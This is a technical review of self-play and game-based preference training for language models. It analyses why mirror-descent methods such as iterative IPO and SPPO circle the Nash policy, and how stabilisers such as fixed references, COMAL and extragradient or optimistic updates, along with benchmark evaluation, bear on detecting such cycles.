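# Oscillation and stabilised game solvers in language-model alignment: what the experiments show

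## Preference games, and what would count as oscillation

Preference training teaches a chat model which answers people like better. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled by a preference oracle, which may be a person, a trained preference model or a second language model acting as judge. Some recent methods treat preference training as a game that the model plays against itself. Game theory predicts that the simplest of these methods will circle the solution instead of settling on it, and researchers have proposed several remedies. It takes experiments to find out whether the circling happens in real language models and whether the remedies are what improves those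 models.

### Training on pairs, once and in rounds

Here a language model is a policy π, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model r that gives each response a single score, then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses. The Bradley–Terry model usually links these scores to preference labels. In it, response y beats response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace this model to older research on perception and on travellers' choice of transport. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

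Training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two policies assign to a response, and τ sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers.

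The same paper showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any reward r, the best policy under the penalty has the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Solving this for r expresses the reward through the policy itself, plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet. Write h(y) for log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one. Putting the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry model then gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

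DPO loss = −log σ( τ · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)] )

This loss keeps falling as the margin h(y_w) − h(y_l) grows, however large the margin already is. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a finite target for the margin instead:

IPO loss = ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

The IPO loss is derived from an objective that uses no reward scores. This objective is the share of comparisons the policy wins against responses from some sampling policy μ, minus τ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and training maximises it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that the squared loss keeps the policy's probability ratios close to those of the reference, whereas minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not guarantee this.

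Both methods began as offline procedures on a fixed dataset. Their iterative forms proceed in rounds. In each round the current model generates two or more responses to every prompt, the oracle labels them, and the DPO or IPO loss turns the labelled pairs into the next model. The developer also decides whether the reference stays where it was or moves to the current model. For IPO, theory gives the exact result of a perfectly executed round that starts from policy π_t:

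π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_t)/τ )

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the current policy.

### The game and its solution

Suppose the oracle favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. A reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, so any single score gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong. Majority votes can produce such a cycle even when each annotator has a consistent ranking, and judging models produce them too. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) name two sources, inconsistency on a single criterion and combining several criteria into one verdict. They found that asking the judge about each criterion separately reduced the cycles but did not remove them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a related explanation, that a model's cyclic choices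 can come from switching between several coherent rankings across repeated comparisons.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed dropping the score and working directly with the comparisons. In their preference game, two players each choose a policy. The first receives the win rate P(π ≻ π′), the share of comparisons that its policy wins against the other's, and the second receives the remainder. The solution is the Nash policy, which has the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Because both players have the same options, the Nash policy wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy, though it may have to randomise to do so. In one example, three types of people in almost equal numbers favour different responses. The reward-maximising policy always gives the same response, and a slight change in the proportions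 switches it to another. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time.

The distance of a policy from this solution is its duality gap. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, define it as

DualGap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″)

By symmetry, the gap equals twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. A policy that loses 60% of comparisons to its best opponent has a gap of 0.2, and the Nash policy has a gap of zero. A short program can compute the gap in a game with a handful of responses. For a language model, computing it requires searching all possible policies for the best opponent, which Zhang and colleagues call infeasible at the scale of current models. Experimenters instead use win rates against the few opponents they have.

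Many algorithms instead solve a regularised game, which penalises each player by τ times the KL divergence of its policy from the reference. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash policy. That policy differs from the Nash policy of the original game and, as Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) stress in *COMAL*, no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every opponent. Iterative IPO with a fixed reference is one of these algorithms, since Calandriello and colleagues showed that its expected gradient equals that of self-play in the regularised game. Iterative DPO follows the same procedure but generally has a different fixed point. On a prompt with only two possible responses, the two methods have the same fixed point only if the oracle is indifferent between the responses.

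How much this matters in practice depends on how cyclic real oracles are, and the cyclicity measured so far is modest. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time. Its verdicts broke transitivity on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. When they averaged the verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycle among 20 models. Successive checkpoints of one training run are close in strength, which is where GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent, but intransitivity on a few per cent of prompts gives little reason to expect visible rotation.

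Results from preference models are consistent with this. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that a plain Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 70.10% in a test of preference modelling, while a general model able to represent cycles scored 70.08%. A hybrid with a separate cyclic component beat both, so the cyclic part of the data carries some information but does not dominate.

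### Why the last model may circle

The basic algorithm for games of this kind is mirror descent, also called multiplicative weights. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

The step size η sets how far one update moves the policy. Iterative IPO with the reference reset to the current model every round is the same update, with η = 1/τ. In a cyclic game, the update raises the probability of whichever response beats the most probable one. That response then becomes the most probable, the update starts to raise the response that beats it, and the policy circles the Nash policy without reaching it.

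The average iterate, a mixture of all the policies produced during training, does converge. To deploy it, a company would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues consider the storage and computation this requires prohibitive, and Liu and colleagues note that the practice is uncommon. Developers deploy the last iterate, the final model of the run, and the theorem about averages does not guarantee that it converges. Munos and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs less storage and computation, a moving average of the model's parameters, but this only approximates a mixture of the models' outputs.

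Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when the IPO loop becomes unstable. Let α run from 0 (a fixed reference) to 1 (a reference that moves to the current model every round), and let λ be the share of responses sampled from the current model. For a symmetric cycle of three responses, each beating the next with probability ½ + a, the Nash policy repels the iterates whenever

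α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

With α = 1 and any sampling from the current model, this holds for every step size. Oscillation can also occur with a fixed reference. If all responses come from the current model and a = 0.3, the loop becomes unstable once τ falls below about 0.17. This threshold does not transfer directly to a language model, because the result assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, and real rounds take a limited number of gradient steps.

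In the same analysis, the settings that cause oscillation in a cyclic game cause collapse when preferences are strongly transitive. The policy concentrates on the top-ranked response and loses its variety. Experiments can therefore show damage from aggressive updates even when the preferences contain no cycle.

The proposed stabilisers change the update in one of four ways.

- A fixed reference pulls every update back towards one unchanging policy, which damps the rotation. The last iterate can then settle, but on the solution of the regularised game.
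- A moving reference stays in place for a while, then jumps to the current policy, and the process starts again. Proximal-point methods and some magnetic ones work like this, and in theory their last iterate reaches the Nash policy of the original game.
- An extragradient update takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and applies them to the policy from which it started. This look-ahead counteracts the rotation at the price of a second set of comparisons.
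- An optimistic update extrapolates from the win rates of earlier rounds to estimate the next ones, which saves the second set of comparisons. The guarantee need not cover the last iterate: Zhou and colleagues list one such method, ONPO, as convergent only on average.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most experiments on language models report results on at least one of three public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

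This judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled (LC) win rate. The same two requests still moved the LC win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%, a gap of almost ten points, which is more than many papers claim for a new training method.

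Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, on a five-point scale and in both orders. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard and reports how often benchmarks separate two models with non-overlapping confidence intervals. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval's LC win rate 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions. A judge grades each answer on its own, and papers usually report the average grade. A change of a few hundredths in that average between two rounds is weak evidence that the model got better or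 worse.

None of the three can reveal a cycle by itself, because each gives a checkpoint a single score, and single scores always produce a ranking. If a training run passes through rock, paper and scissors in turn, every checkpoint scores exactly 50% against a baseline that plays all three equally, so a full rotation appears as a flat line. Against a baseline that always plays rock, the score rises at paper and falls at scissors, as it would if the model had improved and then deteriorated. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline also reordered the ranking of real models. Detecting a cycle requires matches between the checkpoints themselves, ideally between every pair.

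### Four explanations for a falling curve

If a benchmark score climbs for two or three rounds and then drops, the cause could be cycling. The score could also drop because the policy is exploiting errors in the training oracle (over-optimisation), because its responses have grown longer and the score is length-controlled, or because it has nothing more to learn from the training prompts. The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation if the newest model played its predecessors on held-out prompts.

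| Explanation | Against older checkpoints, training oracle | Same matches, independent judge | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Beats its immediate predecessor, loses to an older checkpoint | The same reversal if the judge shares the cyclic preference; otherwise quality that rises and falls | Earlier behaviour returns; smaller steps or a stabiliser remove the pattern |
| Over-optimisation | Beats all of them | Loses to some of them, and to more as training goes on | The gap between the two judges widens with distance from the reference |
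| Growth in length | Beats all of them, with longer answers | Often still beats them, because many judges favour length | The advantage shrinks between answers of equal length; raw and LC win rates part |
| Exhausted prompts | About even with recent checkpoints; after overfitting, loses to its predecessor too | The same result | Fresh prompts restore progress |

Cycling and over-optimisation can produce the same curve on a public leaderboard, so only matches against older checkpoints can distinguish them. The evidence for a cycle is that each model beats the one before it, yet the last loses to an earlier one. A loss to an old checkpoint is not enough by itself, because an overfitted model also loses to old checkpoints.

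An independent judge is a weaker control for length than for over-optimisation. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Two judges may therefore agree because they share a bias. Collapse also makes a run look as though its prompts were exhausted, even if they are new, because the oracle has almost nothing to compare once the policy gives nearly the same answer every time to a given prompt.

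Measurement can also produce apparent cycles. Judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, usually the first. When Xu and colleagues assigned positions at random and asked for a single verdict, they found a few cycles between whole models that were absent when the judge saw both orders. Sampling error also matters, because on 805 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. A reversal of two or three points between checkpoints could therefore be chance, and a cycle exists only if every link in it holds.

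## Small games in which the solution is known

Results from a game with three responses are much less ambiguous than a benchmark curve. The solution takes a few lines of algebra, every update has an exact formula, and the update rule changes the policy directly, without a neural network, so if a method circles, the rule itself is the cause.

### One step in a three-response game

Liu and colleagues built a three-response game with a known solution to compare training methods. Response b beats a in 90% of comparisons, c beats b in 90%, and a beats c in 80%. The only Nash policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11, and every response wins half its comparisons against it. All methods start from a policy that chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

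Against this starting policy, a wins 39% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), b wins 46% and c wins 64%. Mirror descent with η = 1 multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.39, e^0.46 and e^0.64 and rescales them to sum to one, which gives about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). Probability shifts towards c, which beats b, the most likely response. Response a already had less probability than in the solution, and the update lowers it further.

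The KL divergence from the Nash policy π* to the current policy measures whether this step helped. From the update rule,

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z − η · [P(π* ≻ π_t) − ½]

where Z = Σ π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½]), summed over the responses

The bracket in the first line is zero because every response wins exactly half its comparisons against π*. The change is therefore log Z, here about 0.005. It can never be negative, because Z is an average of exponentials, which is at least as large as the exponential of the average exponent. A policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so the average exponent is zero and Z is at least 1. Z equals 1 only if all three win rates are the same, which happens only at the Nash policy, π*. From any other policy that gives all three responses some probability, every exact step moves further from π*, whatever the step size.

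The argument depends on a Nash policy that assigns positive probability to every response. If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives that response, the bracket is positive, and small steps do reduce the divergence.

The table compares this step with two of the remedies, each applied once from the same start.

| Move | New policy (a, b, c) | KL from the Nash policy | Duality gap |
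|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | 0.122 | 0.280 |
| Mirror descent, η = 1 | (0.178, 0.478, 0.343) | 0.127 | 0.276 |
| Extragradient, η = 1 | (0.184, 0.470, 0.346) | 0.117 | 0.266 |
| Exact solution of the regularised game, τ = 0.1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | 0.021 | 0.059 |

The extragradient step uses the mirror-descent result as its trial policy. The two steps produce nearly the same policy, but the mirror-descent step raises the divergence by 0.005 and the extragradient step lowers it by about as much. The duality gap falls slightly even in the mirror-descent row, because it rises and falls during each cycle. A single fall in the gap therefore does not show that a method is converging.

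### Small steps and large steps

Close to the Nash policy, one update multiplies a small deviation by a matrix whose relevant eigenvalues are 1 ± iηω. The imaginary part turns the deviation, and because the modulus exceeds 1, it also stretches it. The speed of rotation ω depends on how lopsided the comparisons are:

ω² = Σ π*(y) · π*(y′) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½]², summed over the three pairs

For this game ω² = (12 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.16)/121 ≈ 0.044, so ω is about 0.21. A full lap takes 2π/(ηω), or about 30/η updates. With η = 0.3, the value Liu and colleagues used, that is about 100 updates. Over one lap the deviation grows by a factor of roughly e^(0.66η), which is 1.9 for η = 1 and 1.2 for η = 0.3, so smaller steps reduce the growth per lap but do not eliminate it.

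Play oscillates more slowly when the cyclic preferences are weaker. If each of three responses beats the next with probability ½ + a, one full oscillation takes about 10.9/(aη) updates, where η is the step size. With a = 0.05 and η = 1, that is more than 200 updates.

Mirror descent adds up the win rates of all earlier rounds, so as the step size η grows, each update approaches a best response to the average of all past policies. With very large steps, the policy jumps from its starting point to c, then to a, then to b, and back to c. It stays longer at each response as the history accumulates: one update at c, two at a, three at b, then six at c. If the reference stays fixed and τ is tiny, each update depends only on the current policy, so the model moves to a new response every round and completes a cycle in exactly three rounds.

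Language-model experiments often use settings that look like the second regime. Liu and colleagues searched values of η between 10 and 1,000 (1/η between 0.001 and 0.1) in their language-model tests. If each round reached its exact optimum and the preferences were as cyclic as in this game, three or four rounds would be enough to reveal a reversal. If limited training makes a round equivalent to an exact step with η = 0.3, a three-round run covers only 3% of a lap, and its benchmark scores could rise steadily whether or not the method is stable.

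### Which methods circled

Liu and colleagues ran five methods on the game, with η = 0.3 throughout and enough samples in each round to make sampling error unimportant.

Iterative DPO jumped between nearly deterministic policies. The proposed explanation is that each round ends with a policy that almost always gives one response, and the next batch of comparisons favours the response that beats it. Every response loses to another, so the jumps continue. Iterative IPO with a moving reference is mirror descent apart from sampling error, and it spiralled outwards, as calculated above. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) followed almost the same path. SPPO trains each response's log probability ratio to match its win rate, using a fixed value in place of the normalising constant log Z. This approximation made little difference in this game.

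Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy to each mirror-descent step. It settled at the solution of the regularised game, which differs from the Nash policy and is shown for τ = 0.1 in the last row of the table. The strongest opponent of that policy always plays c and wins 52.9% of comparisons against it, compared with 64% against the starting policy. INPO thus removed nearly four-fifths of the duality gap and could remove no more without a weaker pull. It settled because each update shrinks a deviation by ητ, or 3%, while the rotation stretches it by only about 0.2%. The step size here was 0.3, but the convergence theorem covers step sizes only up to 0.196 for this τ, so its bound is conservative.

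COMAL, Liu and colleagues' method, runs INPO for 25 updates, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats this for 200 rounds. It was the only one of the five methods to reach the Nash policy, and the plotted gap falls to around 10⁻¹¹. Moving to the exact solution of a regularised game never increases the KL divergence from the Nash policy, whatever the value of τ. The first such move would cut it from 0.122 to 0.021. In the experiment, 25 updates cover only about half the distance to each solution, so COMAL converged without solving any regularised game exactly. The later version of the paper proves convergence for approximate solutions too, provided each stage makes enough progress.

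The comparison shows that, in a strongly cyclic game, exact updates with a moving reference go in circles and the two stabilised methods do not. It does not include extragradient or optimistic updates, which Liu and colleagues wrote out for language models but left others to test at large scale.

### Sampling, the reference and matrices from human ratings

The instability condition of Chen and colleagues in the previous section depends on how far the reference moves each round (α) and on the share of fresh samples (λ). They also proved a guarantee of stability for any preference matrix. The loop converges to a single policy from every starting point if

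α + λ‖A‖/(2τ) < 1

where A is the matrix of win rates minus ½, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value. For a symmetric cycle with a = 0.3, a fixed reference and only fresh samples, this guarantees convergence when τ is above about 0.26. Between that value and the instability threshold of about 0.17, small disturbances die out, but the theorem does not cover every start.

The same reasoning explains why two methods that aim at the same regularised solution behave differently in the three-response game. INPO settled with τ = 0.1, but exact rounds of iterative IPO with a fixed reference would circle the solution once τ fell below about 0.2. An exact IPO round corresponds to an INPO step with η = 1/τ, which is 10 at τ = 0.1, whereas INPO used η = 0.3. A fixed reference damps the rotation only when the steps are also small enough.

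For transitive preferences, Chen and colleagues find that λ/(τ(1 − α)) controls collapse, and that a more varied reference policy cannot prevent collapse. When α = 1, the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, falls at every step after some point and tends to zero.

The experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 model responses on several attributes, such as helpfulness. The researchers took four responses to each prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and used the function σ to convert the difference in scores into a win probability, which gave a matrix of win probabilities for each prompt. After filtering, they had 118 matrices with a cycle and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they ran the exact update on each for 3,000 iterations.

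On the cyclic matrices, the average size of the oscillation grew with α and with λ/τ. At large values it varied widely between matrices, so the same settings can make one cyclic game oscillate visibly and leave another nearly still. On the transitive matrices, raising α and λ/τ drove the entropy close to zero. Both results agree with the theory, which is expected because the update contains no training error.

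The way the paper constructs its matrices does not fully support its conclusion that oscillation arises broadly in matrices generated from real human feedback. If all the comparisons for a prompt used the same attribute, the formula would be a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot produce a cycle. All 118 cycles therefore come from switching attributes between pairs. An annotator may well do something similar, but here a random draw imposes the switching. Even so, only 2.3% of the matrices that survived the filter contained a cycle, and collapse is a much more common risk than oscillation in this sample.

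### Optimistic updates in larger games

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, tested optimistic multiplicative weights on games with 10 and 100 responses. This method uses the win rates of the previous trial policy as a forecast. They proved that its last iterate approaches the Nash policy of the original game at a steady exponential rate after an initial phase. The proof requires that some Nash policy give every response a positive probability and that η be less than 1/(2L), where L is the largest distance of any win rate from ½.

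In Liu and colleagues' game, L is 0.4, so the guarantee holds for η below 1.25. Near that game's Nash policy, extragradient steps stop damping the rotation when η reaches 1/ω, or about 4.8. Both results therefore apply only to small steps. If a training round on a language model really moved the policy as far as an exact update with η = 500, neither result would guarantee that the policy settles.

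A few reversals early in a short training run are compatible with a working stabiliser. In a three-response cycle started near a pure policy, the optimistic method oscillated first and converged only later. The proved bound on the length of this initial phase grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the limiting Nash policy, though the researchers believe the bound is loose. The assumption that this policy gives every response positive probability looks doubtful for a language model, since a good policy has no reason to do so for every possible string of text. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Cai and others that the last iterate of the optimistic method can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions.

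The researchers generated random games whose solutions they could control. In the tabular version, the program stored one adjustable number for each of 10 responses. In the neural version, a small three-layer network produced the probabilities of 100 responses. The researchers tuned each method on 100 sampled games, choosing the settings that converged most often and then those with the smallest final gap.

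In the tabular games, the optimistic method converged exponentially on every matrix. Regularised mirror descent and EGPO, an extragradient method, stopped at a gap determined by the penalty strength of 0.001. The optimistic method also did best with the neural policy. Its selected learning rate in that setting was 100, the largest value in the search grid, so a wider search might have found a better one.

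SPPO and two stabilised methods, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) and the optimistic ONPO, failed to converge in these games even after tuning. All three define each new policy as the solution of an inner optimisation problem, and the experiment allowed at most ten gradient steps for each problem. They still took three to ten times as long to run as the methods with direct updates. The researchers suspect that ten steps were too few, so the failures provide little evidence about the stability of the exact updates. They show that a theoretical guarantee can fail to hold when the inner optimisation is incomplete, even with 10 responses. Every training round on a language model contains an inner optimisation of this kind, but the team lacked the resources to repeat the test on one.

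### Solving the game over real responses

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) used real responses instead of artificial ones and involved no training. For each prompt, its procedure, called Best-of-Nash, draws up to 64 responses from a fixed language model, and a preference model compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 responses. A standard linear program then finds the Nash policy over those responses, and the system samples its answer from that policy.

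A second version replaces the linear program with an optimistic form of mirror descent and returns the average iterate. Storing the average takes only 64 numbers per prompt, so it does not matter whether the last iterate cycles. The win rate barely changed when the researchers varied the step size.

The test used 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with a reference answer in both orders, and draws counted as half a win. The last column shows results for a simpler rule, Borda selection, which picks the answer with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

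| Dataset | Untouched model | Best-of-Nash | Mirror descent | Borda selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Selecting among 64 responses raised the win rate by 10 to 25 points. Solving the game exactly added only one to three points over Borda selection, and with 100 prompts a difference of that size could be due to chance. A single very large mirror-descent step, starting from a policy that gives all 64 responses equal probability, would make the same choice as Borda selection. On these prompts, one step of the simplest algorithm would therefore have given nearly all of the measured benefit of the equilibrium.

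Hosseini and colleagues found that this was because the Borda winner beat every other response in 73.8% of the 64-response samples. In those samples, the Nash policy always gives that response, and small mirror-descent steps lead straight to it. A cycle among the leading responses is possible only in the remaining 26.2%. This share is larger than the few per cent of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo broke transitivity among three answers, but a cycle has far more chances to form among 64 responses.

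The researchers argue that the agreement reflects this dataset and does not make the equilibrium redundant, because Borda selection guarantees nothing when no response beats all the others. Their evaluation could not clearly show an advantage for the equilibrium, because it measures the average win rate against one reference answer per prompt, whereas the Nash policy protects against the strongest opponent. Measuring the duality gap on the prompts without an overall winner would test the claim directly.

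They also compared direct solving with training. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had a 34.2% win rate on HelpSteer2. One epoch of training with Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, raised this to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and the mirror-descent version 52.0%, using the same preference model and leaving the network unchanged. The comparison is uneven because direct solving can examine 64 candidates for every test prompt, while the trained model answers without comparing candidates, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Still, the gap between the trained model and the direct solution was several times larger than the gap between the exact equilibrium and Borda selection in the earlier tests.

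## The first language-model tests: Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO

Three game-based methods for training language models appeared between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, and later papers on stabilisers use them as baselines. Nash-MD and INPO pull the policy towards a fixed reference, while SPPO is mirror descent without a stabiliser. All three outperformed some version of RLHF or iterative DPO. The papers give enough detail to check how much of the improvement could have come from preventing oscillation.

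### Nash-MD and the blended opponent

Mirror descent measures each response's win rate against the current policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, measures it against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_mix) )

A geometric mixture averages log probabilities. With a weight of 0.125 on the reference, a response that is 100 times as likely under the current policy as under the reference is only about 56 times as likely under the mixture as under the reference, before rescaling. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game starts each update from the same mixture, so Nash-MD changes only the opponent.

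Munos and colleagues proved that, with a suitably decreasing step size, the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy to the last iterate is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T exact updates. Shani and others showed in 2024 that ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game also converges in the last iterate, but its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy. In theory, then, self-play with this penalty need not cycle. At the experiment's settings of τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the Nash-MD bound is 12.5, which is too large to guarantee that even exact updates would end near the solution.

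The language-model version makes further approximations. There is no efficient way to sample whole responses from the mixture, so the program blends the two models' next-token probabilities, which gives a somewhat different distribution. It also takes a single gradient step instead of solving the full optimisation problem in the theory. The weight on the reference becomes a separate setting, β, which ranges from 0, where the model plays against itself, to 1, where it plays against the fixed reference.

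Changing β also changes the solution. Calandriello and colleagues showed that, once training settles, the mixture is the Nash policy of a regularised game with penalty strength τ/(1−β), and the trained policy is the best reply to that mixture. A sweep over β therefore compares runs with different solutions as well as different training dynamics.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues trained T5X-L, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. Their training oracle was a 3-billion-parameter preference model fitted to 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with human raters on about 78% of test pairs, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. Every run started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference, and lasted 10,000 steps. They chose τ = 0.008 for all the game-based runs and τ = 0.05 for the RLHF baseline after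 trying several values for each.

A much larger model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most 2.3 points. The table shows the results across the sweep.

| Weight on the reference, β | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
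| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison, under both the judge and the training objective. Its 59.8% win rate against RLHF is the figure usually associated with Nash-MD. The results do not vary smoothly with β. The model with β = 0.25 was about level with self-play, although the settings on either side both clearly beat self-play. The margin of error covers the choice of summaries but not the variation between training runs. In a similar experiment described below, win rates between close methods varied by two to four points across repeated runs. The nine-point lead over self-play is larger than that, but it comes from the best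 of several settings.

Incomplete optimisation is a simpler explanation than cycling for the poor result at β = 1. This model was trained to maximise its regularised win rate against the fine-tuned model, but it scored 93.3%, the lowest of all the trained models. Munos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted the preference model by specialising against this one opponent, but in that case it should have scored well on its training objective. An opponent that loses more than nine comparisons in ten provides little information about how to improve further, which would also explain why results decline as β rises above 0.5.

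PaLM 2's verdicts contain a cycle. RLHF beat self-play with 51.1%, self-play beat a model built from a moving average of parameters with 51.2%, and that model beat RLHF with 51.0%. All three results are within the margin of error of 50%, so they are weak evidence of a real cycle. Munos and colleagues mention cycling as a possible weakness of self-play, but they compared only final models from different methods, not checkpoints of one run. They describe the experiment as an illustration of how to implement the approach and did not tune each method separately.

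### Online IPO without the blend

Calandriello and colleagues repeated the comparison, tuning each method separately. They kept the judge and the sizes of the policy and preference models the same, but took their prompts from XSum, a set of news articles. Their new method, IPO-MD, draws both responses in each training pair from the Nash-MD mixture and applies the IPO loss. With β = 0 it becomes online IPO, the self-play case, so comparing the two tests the effect of the mixture while keeping the loss the same.

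For each method, the team tried five values of τ and up to 30,000 training steps, and kept the checkpoint that did best against a fixed RLHF model. For IPO-MD and Nash-MD it also tried β = 0.125 and β = 0.25. It then trained each method with three random seeds and played every run of one method against every run of the other, using 2,000 prompts per matchup.

| Match | First method's win rate | Standard deviation across runs |
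|---|---|---|
| Online IPO against IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 points |
| Online IPO against online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 points |
| Online IPO against Nash-MD | 62.1% | 3.0 points |
| IPO-MD against online DPO | 60.0% | 2.8 points |
| IPO-MD against Nash-MD | 60.8% | 2.6 points |
| Online DPO against Nash-MD | 52.0% | 4.1 points |

The mixture made no measurable difference with the IPO loss, and self-play (online IPO) clearly beat Nash-MD, reversing their order in the earlier experiment. One plausible reason is that the IPO loss adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD adjusts only one, which can make its gradient noisier. Munos and colleagues suggest tuning as another possible reason, since they used the same settings for all their game-based methods.

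In both experiments, the penalty already tied the self-play model to a fixed reference, so neither tested unstabilised self-play. The mixture may have added nothing to online IPO because there was no oscillation left to remove. Choosing the best checkpoint would also have hidden any later decline.

### What SPPO fits

SPPO dropped the fixed reference and moved to larger chat models. An exact mirror-descent step changes the log probability of each response by η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z, where Z is the normalising constant. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit this change by least squares, with η/2 in place of log Z:

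SPPO loss = ( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½] )²

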